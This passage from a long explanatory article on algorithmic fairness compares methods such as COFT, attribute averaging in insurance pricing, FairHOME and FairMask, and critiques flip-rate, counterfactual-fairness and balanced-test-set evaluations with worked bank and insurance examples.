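3. COFT blends the two sets of scores: blended score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × masked score. With λ = 0, masking has no effect on the blend, and with λ = 1, only the masked prompt counts.
4. COFT converts the scores into probabilities and keeps only tokens that are likely enough under both the blended and the masked scores. It sets the cut-off in advance using separate examples.
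5. It picks the next token from those that remain, adds it to both versions and repeats the process.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested COFT on six language models and report that it reduced standard bias measures by 30% to 55%. With LLaMA-2-13B, the rate of biased answers on a question-answering test fell from 27% to 14%, and the gap in a hiring test fell from 18.4 to 11.8 percentage points. Accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 47.9% to 47.5%, and the model wrote about 10% more slowly. All six models are several generations old, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

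COFT also did better than rewriting the whole prompt in neutral language. In a test with the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, neutral rewriting cut a measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.28, while COFT cut it to 0.11 with slightly better accuracy. COFT also has the advantage of comparing the two versions as the model writes, instead of correcting only the prompt.

But COFT can only reduce the influence of words that a person or another program has marked as sensitive. Fayyazi and colleagues state that COFT isn't a universal detector of implicit bias. If a CV lists a hobby typical of women and nobody marks it for masking, the hobby appears in both prompts and COFT has no difference to reduce.

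One example in the COFT paper is a sentence about a nurse who finishes his rounds. COFT masks "he" but leaves "nurse", so the masked version may suggest a woman more strongly than the original.

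## What happens if predictions are averaged over every value of the attribute?

FairMask guesses an applicant's sex from their other features, so working hours or a first name can affect the score through the guess. To avoid this, the bank can train its classifier with the sex column, score each applicant once as a man and once as a woman, and average the two scores using the same weights for everyone.

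In the bank's linear example, half of the applicants are men, so each score gets a weight of one half:

| | Score as a man | Score as a woman | Averaged score | Attribute-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Short hours | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.383 |

Long hours are still worth 0.3 after averaging. The attribute-blind model raises this to about 0.38, because hours take over part of the effect of sex. The two methods combine the same two scores with different weights. Averaging uses the shares of men and women in the whole population:

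averaged score = P(man) · score as a man + P(woman) · score as a woman

The attribute-blind model in effect uses the probability of each sex given the applicant's hours instead.

For a linear score, averaging leaves the same gap between men and women, here 0.12, as entering a constant does. The two methods can give different results when the model isn't linear. In the earlier example, where long hours added 0.3 to a woman's score and 0.5 to a man's, averaging adds 0.4 for everyone who works long hours.

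### From jobseekers to insurance premiums

The idea of averaging predictions over every value of an attribute comes from economics. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) considers features such as zip codes and credit scores, which help with predictions but correlate with race and other prohibited characteristics. Banning these features would discard legitimate information. Pope and Sydnor's method can remove the proxy effect and still predict more accurately than a model without these features. They illustrated it with data from an American system that selects unemployed people for help finding work.

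IZA World of Labor (2021) describes a variant for profiling jobseekers in which the model is trained with the contentious attributes, then given their population averages when it makes predictions. It warns that this makes the model less accurate. Using average attribute values is guaranteed to give the same result as averaging the predictions only if the model is linear.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, developed the same rule for insurers and call Pope and Sydnor's procedure "essentially the same". They illustrate it with invented data on 589 health insurance customers. The table shows the average number of claims per customer, followed by two ways of predicting it without using the customer's own gender:

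| | Women | Men | Attribute-blind | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Smoking adds 0.027 claims among women and 0.007 among men, but the attribute-blind prediction is 0.053 claims higher for smokers than for non-smokers. This is partly because women claim more often and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. Averaging uses the overall share of women, 44.8%, for both groups, which reduces the difference to 0.016.

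The problem is easier to see in a larger simulation by Lindholm and colleagues. It had 100,000 customers, some with costs related to childbirth, and most smokers were again women. A neural network trained without gender predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers, although smoking had no effect on these costs in the simulation.

Some evidence from real data points to the same problem. According to City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023), standard models of a motor insurance portfolio would overcharge young members of one ethnic minority, compared with prices that ethnicity did not influence directly or indirectly.

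### What averaging leaves unsolved

An insurer that averages predictions may collect too little or too much money. In the smoking example, the customers made 112 claims, but the averaged predictions add up to 110.77. Being a woman adds more claims among smokers (0.074) than among non-smokers (0.054), and averaging ignores the fact that most smokers are women. The totals match when the attribute adds the same amount for everyone, as in the bank's linear score.

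The shortfall is easy to correct. The insurer can add the same amount to every price or raise all prices by 1.1%. It can also change the weights in the average, which don't have to match the population as long as they are the same for everyone. Here a weight of 48.3% on the prediction for women, instead of 44.8%, brings the total to 112. Pricing everyone as a man or everyone as a woman would miss that total by much more than the original average does, covering about 95 and 130 claims respectively.

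Individual predictions can be inaccurate even when the total is right. In the bank's example, 63.3% of applicants with long hours repay, but their averaged score is 0.60. Among those with short hours, 25% repay and the score is 0.30. The scores lose accuracy because they don't use hours as a clue to sex. This can matter commercially, because an insurer may lose the customers it overcharges to a competitor and keep those it undercharges.

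Averaging also leaves any gap between groups that comes from the other features. In the smoking example, women still pay for 0.192 claims on average and men for 0.185, because more women smoke. The gap is much larger with gender-specific prices (0.227 and 0.160) and somewhat larger with attribute-blind ones (0.203 and 0.180). In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) distinguish such demographic disparities from proxy discrimination. Someone who thinks that women's smoking reflects an earlier disadvantage might still object to the remaining gap.

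Averaging can also raise the price for people with a risky habit. If most smokers were men, an attribute-blind model would undercharge smokers, because it would treat them as probably male, and men claim less. Averaging would then raise the price for smokers. Lindholm and colleagues say their method isn't meant to correct historical or current injustices.

Averaging, like using a constant or a shuffled value, can create combinations that the data doesn't contain. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a man with a degree from a girls' college. The insurer could drop the college information, or assume that the difference between men and women is the same for every college, but it couldn't check that assumption.

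### When does the average have a causal meaning?

Lindholm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the averaged price for smokers is the average cost if everyone smoked. Under these assumptions, gender can influence both smoking and claims, and smoking can influence claims, but no unrecorded factor can influence both smoking and claims.

That is a strong requirement. In the bank's case, poor health could make people work shorter hours and also make them default. If the bank has no health records, the 0.3 for long hours partly reflects health, and averaging over sex doesn't remove that effect. Insurers would struggle to rule out such factors, since a motor insurance model typically has more than 50 features. Lindholm and colleagues don't claim that real prices have a causal meaning, and their formula doesn't depend on one. The formula only stops the model from using other features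 to infer the attribute.

Zhang and colleagues say the method removes both the direct and indirect causal effects of sensitive attributes, which is too strong if taken literally. If being a woman leads someone to work shorter hours, for instance because she is expected to look after children, the averaged score still penalises her for those hours. Zhang and colleagues also mention later work that separates the causal routes from an attribute to a price, which would let an insurer accept some routes and block others.

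### FairHOME: a vote among copies

*Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FairHOME, which applies a similar idea to several protected attributes at once. Chen also led the 2023 comparison of 11 fairness methods.

For each new person, FairHOME makes a copy of the record for every other combination of protected attributes and leaves the remaining features unchanged. The existing classifier makes a prediction for the original and for each copy, and the majority decides. Suppose the bank records sex and race with two values each, and approves anyone with at least a 50% predicted chance of repaying. One applicant might get these results:

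| Version of the application | Predicted chance of repaying | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 62% | Approve |
| White woman | 52% | Approve |
| Non-white man | 46% | Refuse |
| Non-white woman | 30% | Refuse |

FairHOME breaks ties by choosing the favourable outcome, so the bank approves the loan. Averaging the four probabilities would give 47.5%, and the bank would refuse the loan. The tie rule helps the customer only if the label called "favourable" is good for them. For the Taiwanese credit data, Chen and colleagues list default as the favourable label, so a tie there would count against the customer.

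Chen and colleagues were inspired by research suggesting that more diverse groups make fairer decisions. But all four votes come from the same classifier, so the copies don't add new opinions as new committee members might. A simpler explanation is that applicants who differ only in sex and race get the same four votes.

An experiment on the Compas data supports this explanation. Compas has three protected attributes in this study (sex, race and age), so the full method gives each person eight votes. When Chen and colleagues used only copies that changed a single attribute, the average fairness improvement was about 30%, compared with 47% for the full method. With single changes, a young Black woman gets four votes, and three of them are still based on her being Black, so her true race still has some influence.

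### How well does FairHOME work?

Chen and colleagues tested FairHOME on 24 tasks, combining six datasets with four types of classifier, and repeated each experiment 20 times. They used six intersectional metrics, which compare subgroups defined by more than one protected attribute.

Three of the metrics are worst-case versions of SPD, AOD and EOD. They take the largest gap between any two subgroups, as in the 2023 comparison. The other three are average-case versions, which average each subgroup's distance from the whole population. If four equally large subgroups have approval rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, they differ from the overall rate of 35% by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. The average-case SPD is therefore 10 points, and the worst-case SPD is 30 points.

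The table shows the mean gap over the 24 tasks, then the percentage by which each method reduced it. The last column is for a variant of FairHOME that also changes features correlated with the protected attributes.

| Metric | Original gap | Gap with FairHOME | Reduction, FairMask | Reduction, FairHOME | Reduction, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case SPD | 0.195 | 0.116 | 28.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% |
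| Worst-case AOD | 0.178 | 0.094 | 39.3% | 47.2% | 45.8% |
| Worst-case EOD | 0.200 | 0.104 | 36.6% | 47.8% | 41.2% |
| Average-case SPD | 0.073 | 0.042 | 32.1% | 42.2% | 66.1% |
| Average-case AOD | 0.065 | 0.031 | 45.3% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| Average-case EOD | 0.077 | 0.034 | 45.7% | 55.3% | 48.0% |

On average, FairHOME reduced the six gaps by 47.5%, while FairMask, the best of the seven existing methods in the study, reduced them by 37.9%. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 79.1% with FairHOME.

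FairHOME's lead over FairMask is consistent but not always large. FairHOME was significantly fairer in 65 of 144 comparisons and FairMask in none, while the other 79 showed no significant difference. The methods were closer for single attributes, with FairHOME significantly narrowing the gap between groups in 120 of 156 cases and FairMask in 107.

The gap formulas predict an advantage of this kind, because only FairMask's guess restores part of the direct effect of sex. But the experiment doesn't show that FairHOME needs all its copies, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with a constant or an attribute-blind model. Averaging the probabilities reduced worst-case SPD by 40.1%, almost the same as counting votes, so the way of combining predictions hardly matters.

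The averages also don't show how widely the results vary between datasets. Compas accounts for only 4 of the 24 tasks but 44% of the total reduction in worst-case SPD. On the Taiwanese credit data, the mean worst-case SPD fell only from 7.4 to 6.8 points.

FairHOME's results on Adult help explain why FairMask barely changed SPD for sex in several later studies of this dataset. Either FairMask's guesses restored the effect of sex, or the classifiers hardly used the sex column. FairHOME changes only sex and race, and it reduced worst-case SPD on Adult by 40% to 48% with all four types of classifier, so these classifiers must have used at least one of the two attributes. This makes it more plausible that FairMask's guesses restored the effect of sex, but not certain, because worst-case SPD covers both attributes and the studies may have kept different columns.

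d'Alosio, Moussa and colleagues (2026) report in *FairRF* that their newer method achieves better intersectional fairness than FairHOME on Adult, Compas and German credit. The method flips some of the protected attributes in the training data and searches for random forest settings that give good combinations of accuracy and fairness. Their paper wrongly describes FairHOME as training several classifiers on altered datasets, but they say they ran the code that FairHOME's developers published.

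### Changing the proxies as well

Proxies may keep part of the gap in place, so the variant in the last column of the table changes them along with the protected attribute. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each of the other features, with the protected attributes as predictors. When someone's sex is changed in a copy, these regressions determine how much to change features such as working hours.

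The variant reduced worst-case SPD by 61.3%, compared with 40.7% for ordinary FairHOME, so other features accounted for much of the gap that remained after replacement. But it reduced worst-case EOD by only 41.2%, compared with 47.8% for ordinary FairHOME. Chen and colleagues suggest that the variant adjusts some features too much or adds noise.

The bank's linear score shows why the two metrics can part ways. Long hours are 40 percentage points more common among men, so the variant adds 0.4 to the hours entry when it turns a woman into a man and subtracts 0.4 when it turns a man into a woman. If the bank then averages the two scores, the gaps between the average man and the average woman are:

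| Method | Gap among all applicants | Gap among those who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| True sex | 0.32 | 0.275 |
| Averaged over sex | 0.12 | 0.075 |
| Averaged over sex, with hours adjusted | 0 | −0.045 |

Adjusting hours closes the overall gap. But men in this example repay more often than women, and the adjusted average scores no longer reflect that difference. Among good borrowers, women now score higher than men. The adjustment also makes the copies unrealistic. For example, a woman with long hours (an entry of 1) becomes a man with an entry of 1.4, which no real applicant has.

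The variant also makes a person's true sex affect their score, which averaging avoids. A woman with long hours scores 0.66 and a man with long hours scores 0.54, because the direction of the adjustment depends on their true sex. Someone who thinks the difference in hours results from discrimination may welcome this as compensation, while someone who considers hours a fair reason for a lending decision would see it as a new form of unequal treatment. The regression can't settle this disagreement, because it uses only correlations.

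## Which fairness tests does replacement pass automatically?

A fairness test provides no evidence about a method that is bound to pass it. For replacement, the clearest case is flip rate, the share of people whose prediction changes when only their protected attribute changes. Peng and colleagues measured it for nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The ordinary random forest's flip rate ranged from 1% for race in the medical data to 31% for age in the bank marketing data, while FairMask's was zero in all nine.

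FairMask was guaranteed a perfect score because its attribute predictor never uses the entry that the test flips. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the score follows from their design choices, but they still count it as a win over the methods they compare with FairMask and conclude that only FairMask ensures "perfect individual fairness".

Masking leaves the random forest unchanged. If someone removes the mask and flips the sex column in Adult, about 20% of the forest's predictions still change. Entering a constant, training without the attribute, refusing everybody, or approving applicants based on their first names would also give a flip rate of zero.

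Flip rate also penalises methods that use the attribute to narrow a gap. Reject option classification, one of the methods compared, treats borderline cases differently depending on their group. On the Adult dataset, its flip rate for sex was 24%, higher than the uncorrected forest's.

A flip rate of zero doesn't even guarantee individual fairness, which Peng and colleagues define as similar people getting similar predictions. The bank in the earlier example gives half a point for every $1,000 of income and every weekly working hour, adds six points for men and approves anyone with at least 50. Suppose FairMask's attribute predictor labels everyone who works more than 40 hours a man. Two women each earn $54,000, but one works 40 hours and the other 41. With their true sex, they score 47 and 47.5, and the bank refuses both. FairMask labels the second woman a man, which raises her score to 53.5,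 so one extra hour gets her the loan. The flip test can't detect this jump because it never compares people with different hours.

A bank can still run the test on the whole system to check that the masking step works, since any result above zero would reveal a bug. The bank can also run it on the classifier alone to see how many decisions depended on the attribute before masking.

### The same test under other names

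van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, use a score based on the same idea. DECAF generates artificial records that are meant to produce fair classifiers. To measure direct discrimination, van Breugel and colleagues set the protected attribute to each of its two values, keep everything else the same and record how much the classifier's predictions differ. They name the score FTU, after fairness through unawareness.

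In one experiment on Adult, they deleted sex before generating the artificial records, which they note makes the FTU score zero, a perfect result. But the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was still 4.4 to 12.0 percentage points, depending on the generator. With the simplest generator, the gap was wider without the sex column (12.0 points) than with it (8.9 points).

van Breugel and colleagues also describe a more general test, conditional fairness, which helps to show exactly what replacement guarantees. It requires equal rates of favourable predictions for men and women who have the same "explanatory" features. Someone has to choose these features:

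- If no feature counts as explanatory, the test is statistical parity.
- If every feature except sex counts, the test is fairness through unawareness. A classifier that gets a constant or a predicted value passes automatically, because people with the same remaining features get the same prediction.
- If only some features count, the result isn't guaranteed. A bank that accepts only debts as an explanation would compare men and women with the same debts, and might find a gap that comes from first names.

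*FairTabGen* (Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues, 2025) uses the FTU score on hospital records, with race as the protected attribute and a long hospital stay as the outcome. The paper reports the score under the heading "counterfactual fairness", next to the difference in rates of positive predictions. On the real records, two of the five classifiers had an FTU score of 0.00, but their rates of positive predictions for Black and white patients differed by 2 and 5 percentage points. These gaps are small, but larger ones can also occur with a score of 0.00.

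### What counterfactual fairness requires

Counterfactual fairness is a stricter test. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced it to capture the idea that a decision is fair if the person would have got the same one as a member of another group. If Ŷ is the prediction, S the protected attribute, X the other features and U the background factors that nobody recorded, the definition is

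P(Ŷ(S←s, U) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(S←s′, U) = y | X = x, S = s)

The arrow means setting the attribute to a value and letting everything that depends on it change as well, whereas the flip test changes only the entry in the attribute's column.

Ruth, one of the bank's earlier applicants, earns $58,000 and works 38 hours a week. Suppose the bank believes that being a woman reduces people's hours, for instance because others expect women to look after children, and describes the effect like this:

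hours = 36 + 8S + U

S is 1 for men and 0 for women. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Use Ruth's record to work out her background factors. She works 38 hours, so U is 2.
2. Change S from 0 to 1.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on sex. As a man, Ruth would work 36 + 8 + 2 = 46 hours.

Her score depends on what the bank enters for sex:

| Value entered for sex | Ruth's actual score | Only the sex entry flipped | Sex and its effect on hours changed |
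|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 48, refused | 54, approved | 58, approved |
| Everyone female | 48, refused | 48, refused | 52, approved |
| FairMask's prediction | 48, refused | 48, refused | 58, approved |

Both kinds of replacement pass the flip test, but neither is counterfactually fair to Ruth. With a constant, she would score four points higher as a man because she would work longer hours. With FairMask, the difference is ten points, the same as when the model uses her true sex, because the longer hours would also lead the attribute predictor to label her a man. FairMask already labels Anna a man, so it reduces her difference from ten points to four, as a constant would.

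Masking can also make a counterfactually fair model unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that can't observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but don't drive more aggressively than others.

Suppose X measures a driver's preference for red, U is aggressiveness, S is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and X = U + S. If expected claims cost $100 × U, a linear model trained on both colour and race will learn

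price = 100X − 100S

This premium equals 100U, so drivers pay only for their aggressiveness. Two drivers with U = 2 both pay $200, whatever their race. If the insurer enters S = 0 for everyone, the driver from the group that likes red pays $300 and the other still pays $200.

The flip test gives the wrong result for both models. The original model fails because changing only the race entry changes the price, while the masked model passes. Training without race wouldn't help either. Kusner and colleagues use the example to show that leaving out an attribute can introduce unfairness.

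They prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things the protected attribute doesn't affect. For example, the bank could use the fact that Ruth works two hours more than expected for a woman. But to calculate that number, it has to know that she is a woman. Correcting features for the effects of sex therefore requires information that masking withholds from the classifier.

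It also requires a causal model, and Kusner and colleagues call the choice of equations a strong assumption. If being a man added two hours instead of eight, Ruth would work 40 hours as a man and score 49 under either kind of replacement. The bank would refuse her as a woman or as a man, so its decision would pass the test. The result depends on how many hours Ruth would work as a man, which nobody can observe, so the bank can't check the assumption directly.

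A flip rate of zero guarantees neither counterfactual fairness nor statistical parity, and researchers disagree about how far those two tests differ. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that an algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies statistical parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. The two tests agree if background factors such as U are equally common among men and women, because scores based on those factors will then have the same distribution in both groups. They can differ if, for example, only the most hard-working women apply for loans.

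### Can someone's sex or race change on its own?

Some critics reject the idea of changing a person's sex or race while keeping other things fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is a mistake to detect racial discrimination by measuring the effect of race on otherwise identical people. Calling an action discriminatory judges it as well as describes it, so a causal effect can't settle whether the action is discriminatory. Kohler-Hausmann argues that we also need an account of the social meanings and practices that make up racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

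Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal models. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into, and it disappeared within departments. A standard causal diagram has one route directly from sex to admission and another through choice of department. Calculating the two effects separately requires assuming modularity, meaning that one can change either route without disturbing the other.

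Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this misunderstands what sex is. In the diagram, sex is a bodily trait that exists first and then causes social consequences. They argue that many of these supposed consequences are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, and that they make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. On this view, the expectation that Ruth will look after children is part of her being a woman, so the bank can't subtract it to find out how it would treat the same person as a man.

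*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a more limited problem. Anyone applying the definition must first choose which imaginary worlds to compare and decide what makes one of them close to the real world. The bank made such a choice when it changed Ruth's hours but not her income.

Despite these objections, the flip test is still meaningful as a test of software, because a bank can change one entry in a record and leave the others as they are. The problem arises if the bank infers that sex made no difference because the entry made none. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question a similar step in social science, where researchers commonly define the effect of race as the effect of how others perceive someone's race, and then equate that effect with discriminatory treatment.

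A defender of causal models could answer that they at least require the bank to write down its assumptions, so others can dispute them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that causal diagrams require researchers to be explicit. They propose instead drawing a diagram of what constitutes a social group and using it to debate which practices are fair. Such a diagram may be a better basis for arguing about discrimination, but the bank can't calculate a score from it.

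### Does FairMask merely hide bias?

Peng and colleagues call the charge that FairMask merely hides bias "demonstrably not true." One of their two replies is that many other fairness methods also alter protected attributes or change predictions directly. This shows that FairMask has precedents, but those methods could also be hiding bias.

Their stronger reply is that they used people's true attributes to measure group gaps. Grouping people by the synthetic attribute can give a very different result. Suppose the bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and its attribute predictor is correct for 70% of each group. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the predictor labels 70 men and 30 women as men, and the bank approves 42 of those men and 12 of those women.

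| Groups based on | "Men" approved | "Women" approved | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sex | 60% | 40% | −0.20 |
| Predicted sex | 54% | 46% | −0.08 |
| Shuffled sex (on average) | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The decisions are the same in all three rows, but grouping by predicted sex brings the gap below the conventional limit of 0.1, and grouping by shuffled sex removes it. Van Breugel and colleagues similarly point out that any artificial dataset can be made to look fair by randomising or deleting the protected attribute, but a classifier trained on it may still treat real groups differently.

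Synthetic groups can also exaggerate a gap. In the earlier example where the bank approved everyone with long hours and nobody with short hours, SPD was −0.40. The attribute predictor also used hours, so the bank approved everyone labelled a man and nobody labelled a woman. Grouping by predicted sex would give an SPD of −1.

Because Peng and colleagues avoided this mistake, the reductions they measured are real changes in how the classifier treated groups, such as men and women, in the test data. But on average, about two-thirds of the original SPD remained, and the measurements can't show how much of that is bias.

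### When the test labels are biased

Wrong labels in the test data can distort EOD, AOD and accuracy, but they don't affect SPD or DI. Peng and colleagues assume that their test data are unbiased and correctly labelled, and say that earlier fairness studies made a similar assumption.

Suppose 60 of the bank's male applicants and 50 of its female applicants would repay, but the records wrongly list 10 of those 50 women as defaulters. The classifier learned from similar records, so it approves only 2 of these 10.

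| | Good borrowers | Approved | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Women, according to the records | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Women, in reality | 50 | 34 | 68% |

The bank would report an EOD of zero, when the real value is −0.12. It would also count its refusals of eight good borrowers as correct when calculating accuracy.

Kusner and colleagues describe how such labels can arise in policing. A city wants to predict crime by neighbourhood and uses arrest records as its labels. Housing is segregated, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. A person without an arrest record may have broken the law without getting caught. Equalising true positive rates wouldn't correct this, because those rates also depend on who got arrested.

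Masking race in such a system could produce a flip rate of zero and a small EOD while the city kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods. To find the problem, the city would need evidence from outside the arrest records, such as surveys of crime victims.

### Matching people from different groups

Even with correct labels, the result depends on who is in the test data. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* tested the same classifier on the full Adult test set and on four selections from it. SPD for sex was 19 points on the full set and 11 to 16 points on the three selections that balanced outcomes, groups or both. It was zero on the fourth, which used a version of propensity score matching.

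The paper proposes matching to remedy the historical bias that a random test set shares with the training data. In medicine, a propensity score is the probability that a patient gets a treatment, given their other characteristics. Researchers compare treated and untreated patients with similar scores to make the two groups more alike. For a fairness test, the natural equivalent would be the probability that an applicant is a man, given income and hours.

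The published procedure fits the "propensity" model to the outcome, such as whether someone has a high income, instead of to the protected attribute. The pseudocode doesn't show how the matching uses the resulting probabilities, but the paper's discussion of limitations makes clear that people count as neighbours when the model predicts similar probabilities for them.

This kind of matching almost guarantees equal rates of favourable predictions. SPD and DI were zero for the matched people in all eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and they would have been about zero even if the classifier had added 20 points to every man's score.

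On Adult, the matched people made up only 19% of the test set. Matching didn't force EOD to zero because EOD also depends on actual outcomes. EOD fell from 23 points to 3 for sex in Adult, but rose by half for race in the medical data.

Matching applicants on their propensity score, here the probability of being a man, could reveal bias in an ordinary classifier. A man and a woman who each get 48 points for income and hours would form a pair, and only he would get the loan, because the bank adds six points for men. But a masked classifier would pass automatically too, because men and women with the same propensity score have, on average, the same mix of other features. A classifier that uses only those features will therefore approve them at the same rate, apart from chance and errors in the propensity model. Finding the bias that remains after masking requires comparing groups whose features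 differ.

### Balanced test sets

A test set can also contain equal numbers of men and women with each outcome. This changes SPD even if the classifier treats everyone exactly as before, because a group's approval rate depends on how many of its members are good borrowers:

approval rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

TPR and FPR are the group's true and false positive rates, and p is its share of good borrowers. In the first set of invented applicants, p was 0.6 for men and 0.5 for women, and their approval rates were 60% and 40%, so SPD was −0.20. If p were 0.5 for both groups, the men's approval rate would be 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 55%. The women's rate would stay at 40%, so SPD would be −0.15.

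That equals the bank's AOD. On a fully balanced test set, SPD equals the standard AOD because SPD then gives equal weight to the gaps in true and false positive rates. Balancing also removes any difference in how often men and women in the set repay, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have an SPD of zero on it, however much repayment rates differed in real life.

Li and colleagues found that balanced test sets had helped language models look fair in several earlier studies, which had reported good results from giving a model a few solved examples in its prompt. They tested such methods on 512 people from the Adult dataset, chosen either at random or to balance groups and outcomes. They report that balancing improved fairness by 36.2% to 138.4%.

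A gap can't shrink by more than 100%, so these figures need some explanation. They show how much larger the gaps were on the random test sets:

| Metric | Increase from balanced to random | Equivalent reduction from balancing |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | 138.4% | 58% |
| EOD | 49.7% | 33% |
| AOD | 36.2% | 27% |

The effect was clearest for SPD. For sex, SPD averaged 7.4 points on balanced data and 16.2 on random data, with the uncorrected baseline included in both averages. EOD hardly differed, averaging 9.3 points on balanced data and 8.9 on random data.

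For race, however, EOD rose from 9.0 to 17.2 points. Small sample size may explain much of this increase. A random sample of 512 people from Adult contains only about a dozen non-white people with high incomes, compared with 128 in a balanced sample, so their true positive rate can vary a lot by chance. Li and colleagues average the absolute values of the gaps, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

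So a balanced test set can help estimate true and false positive rates in a small group, but it gives the wrong SPD for the people a system will judge. A bank could estimate the two rates on balanced data and then use the formula above with the real share of good borrowers in each group. FairMask's published reductions in SPD don't have this problem, because Peng and colleagues tested it on random samples of each dataset.

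## Who can be made worse off by replacement?

The gap between groups can shrink without everyone in the disadvantaged group gaining. When a system can't use someone's true sex, it may rely on features correlated with sex instead, which matters most for people who are atypical of their group.

### People who are untypical of their group

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in prediction. These methods are designed to equalise the groups' rates of favourable decisions. When that attribute is gender, the trained model doesn't receive it as an input, so it can favour women only by scoring people higher for features that are common among women.

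Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants. On average, the women had longer hair than the men and less experience, at 5 years compared with 11. Past employers had considered only experience and mostly hired people with more than about ten years. An ordinary classifier trained on this history hired far more men. One of the methods then brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's, partly by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience whom the ordinary classifier would have hired, and hired some long-haired men with less experience.

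They found a milder version of this in real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender poorly (AUC 0.59). The fairness method still changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection, and 5 of those 43 applicants were women whose other features looked typical of men.

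*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that, for such a programme, the model could favour applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalise applicants in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. Women who enter a male-dominated subfield would then be among those made worse off by the correction.

FairMask also relies on signs of a person's sex, but in the opposite direction. It would change little in the hair-length example, because a classifier trained on that history would not need to give sex any weight. But suppose past employers had valued being a man as much as three extra years of experience. The classifier would keep that bonus after masking, and an attribute predictor that relied on hair length would give it to everyone with short hair. Short-haired women would gain the bonus, long-haired men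 would lose it, and long-haired women would still not get it. In both cases, hair length could determine which of two equally experienced people the classifier favors.

In the earlier bank example, FairMask can't lower a woman's score, because she either gets the six points for men or keeps the score she had. But she can still lose a loan if the number of loans is limited. Anna, whom the attribute predictor labels a man because of her long hours, goes from 48 points to 54. Suppose another woman, Maria, earns $70,000 and works 36 hours a week, which gives her 53 points with or without FairMask. If the bank can lend to only one of them, Maria gets the loan when the bank uses their true sex, and Anna gets it with FairMask. Entering the same sex for everyone would keep Maria ahead.

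Lipton and colleagues prove a more general result about this kind of reordering. If an applicant will repay with probability p, approving them is correct with probability p and refusing them is correct with probability 1 − p. For any fixed approval rates for men and women, the most accurate policy therefore approves the people with the highest p in each group, which usually requires a separate threshold for each sex. A system that ignores true sex can at best match this policy's accuracy. The result also applies to FairMask, because its attribute predictor and classifier together use only the other features.

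On the Adult census data, separate thresholds were as accurate as the method that ignored sex at prediction time, and they raised the ratio of women's to men's favourable predictions from 0.29 to 0.53. But the proof assumes that the bank knows the true probabilities. Separate thresholds also explicitly treat men and women differently, which the law may forbid.

### Gains and losses between groups

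Most fairness experiments report only the gap between groups, which can shrink because one group gains or because the other loses. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured results for each group separately. It tested eight methods, including FairMask, on 44 tasks built from five datasets and four types of classifier. Of these tasks, 32 had one protected attribute and 12 had two.

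For single attributes, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions rose significantly in 64% of cases and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. All eight methods showed this pattern, which Chen and colleagues call zero-sum. Larger improvements in fairness tended to come with larger losses for the advantaged group.

FairMask's average effects were small:

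| | Advantaged group, before → after | Disadvantaged group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions | 48.9% → 47.4% | 34.8% → 36.2% |
| True positive rate | 70.4% → 68.9% | 60.5% → 62.0% |
| False positive rate | 33.4% → 31.4% | 22.9% → 24.5% |

The advantaged group's rate of favourable predictions fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. The fall was statistically significant and large in 10 of the 32 single-attribute tasks (31.3%), the lowest share among the eight methods. The disadvantaged group's rate rose by 1.4 points. It rose significantly in 15 of the 32 tasks and didn't fall significantly in any.

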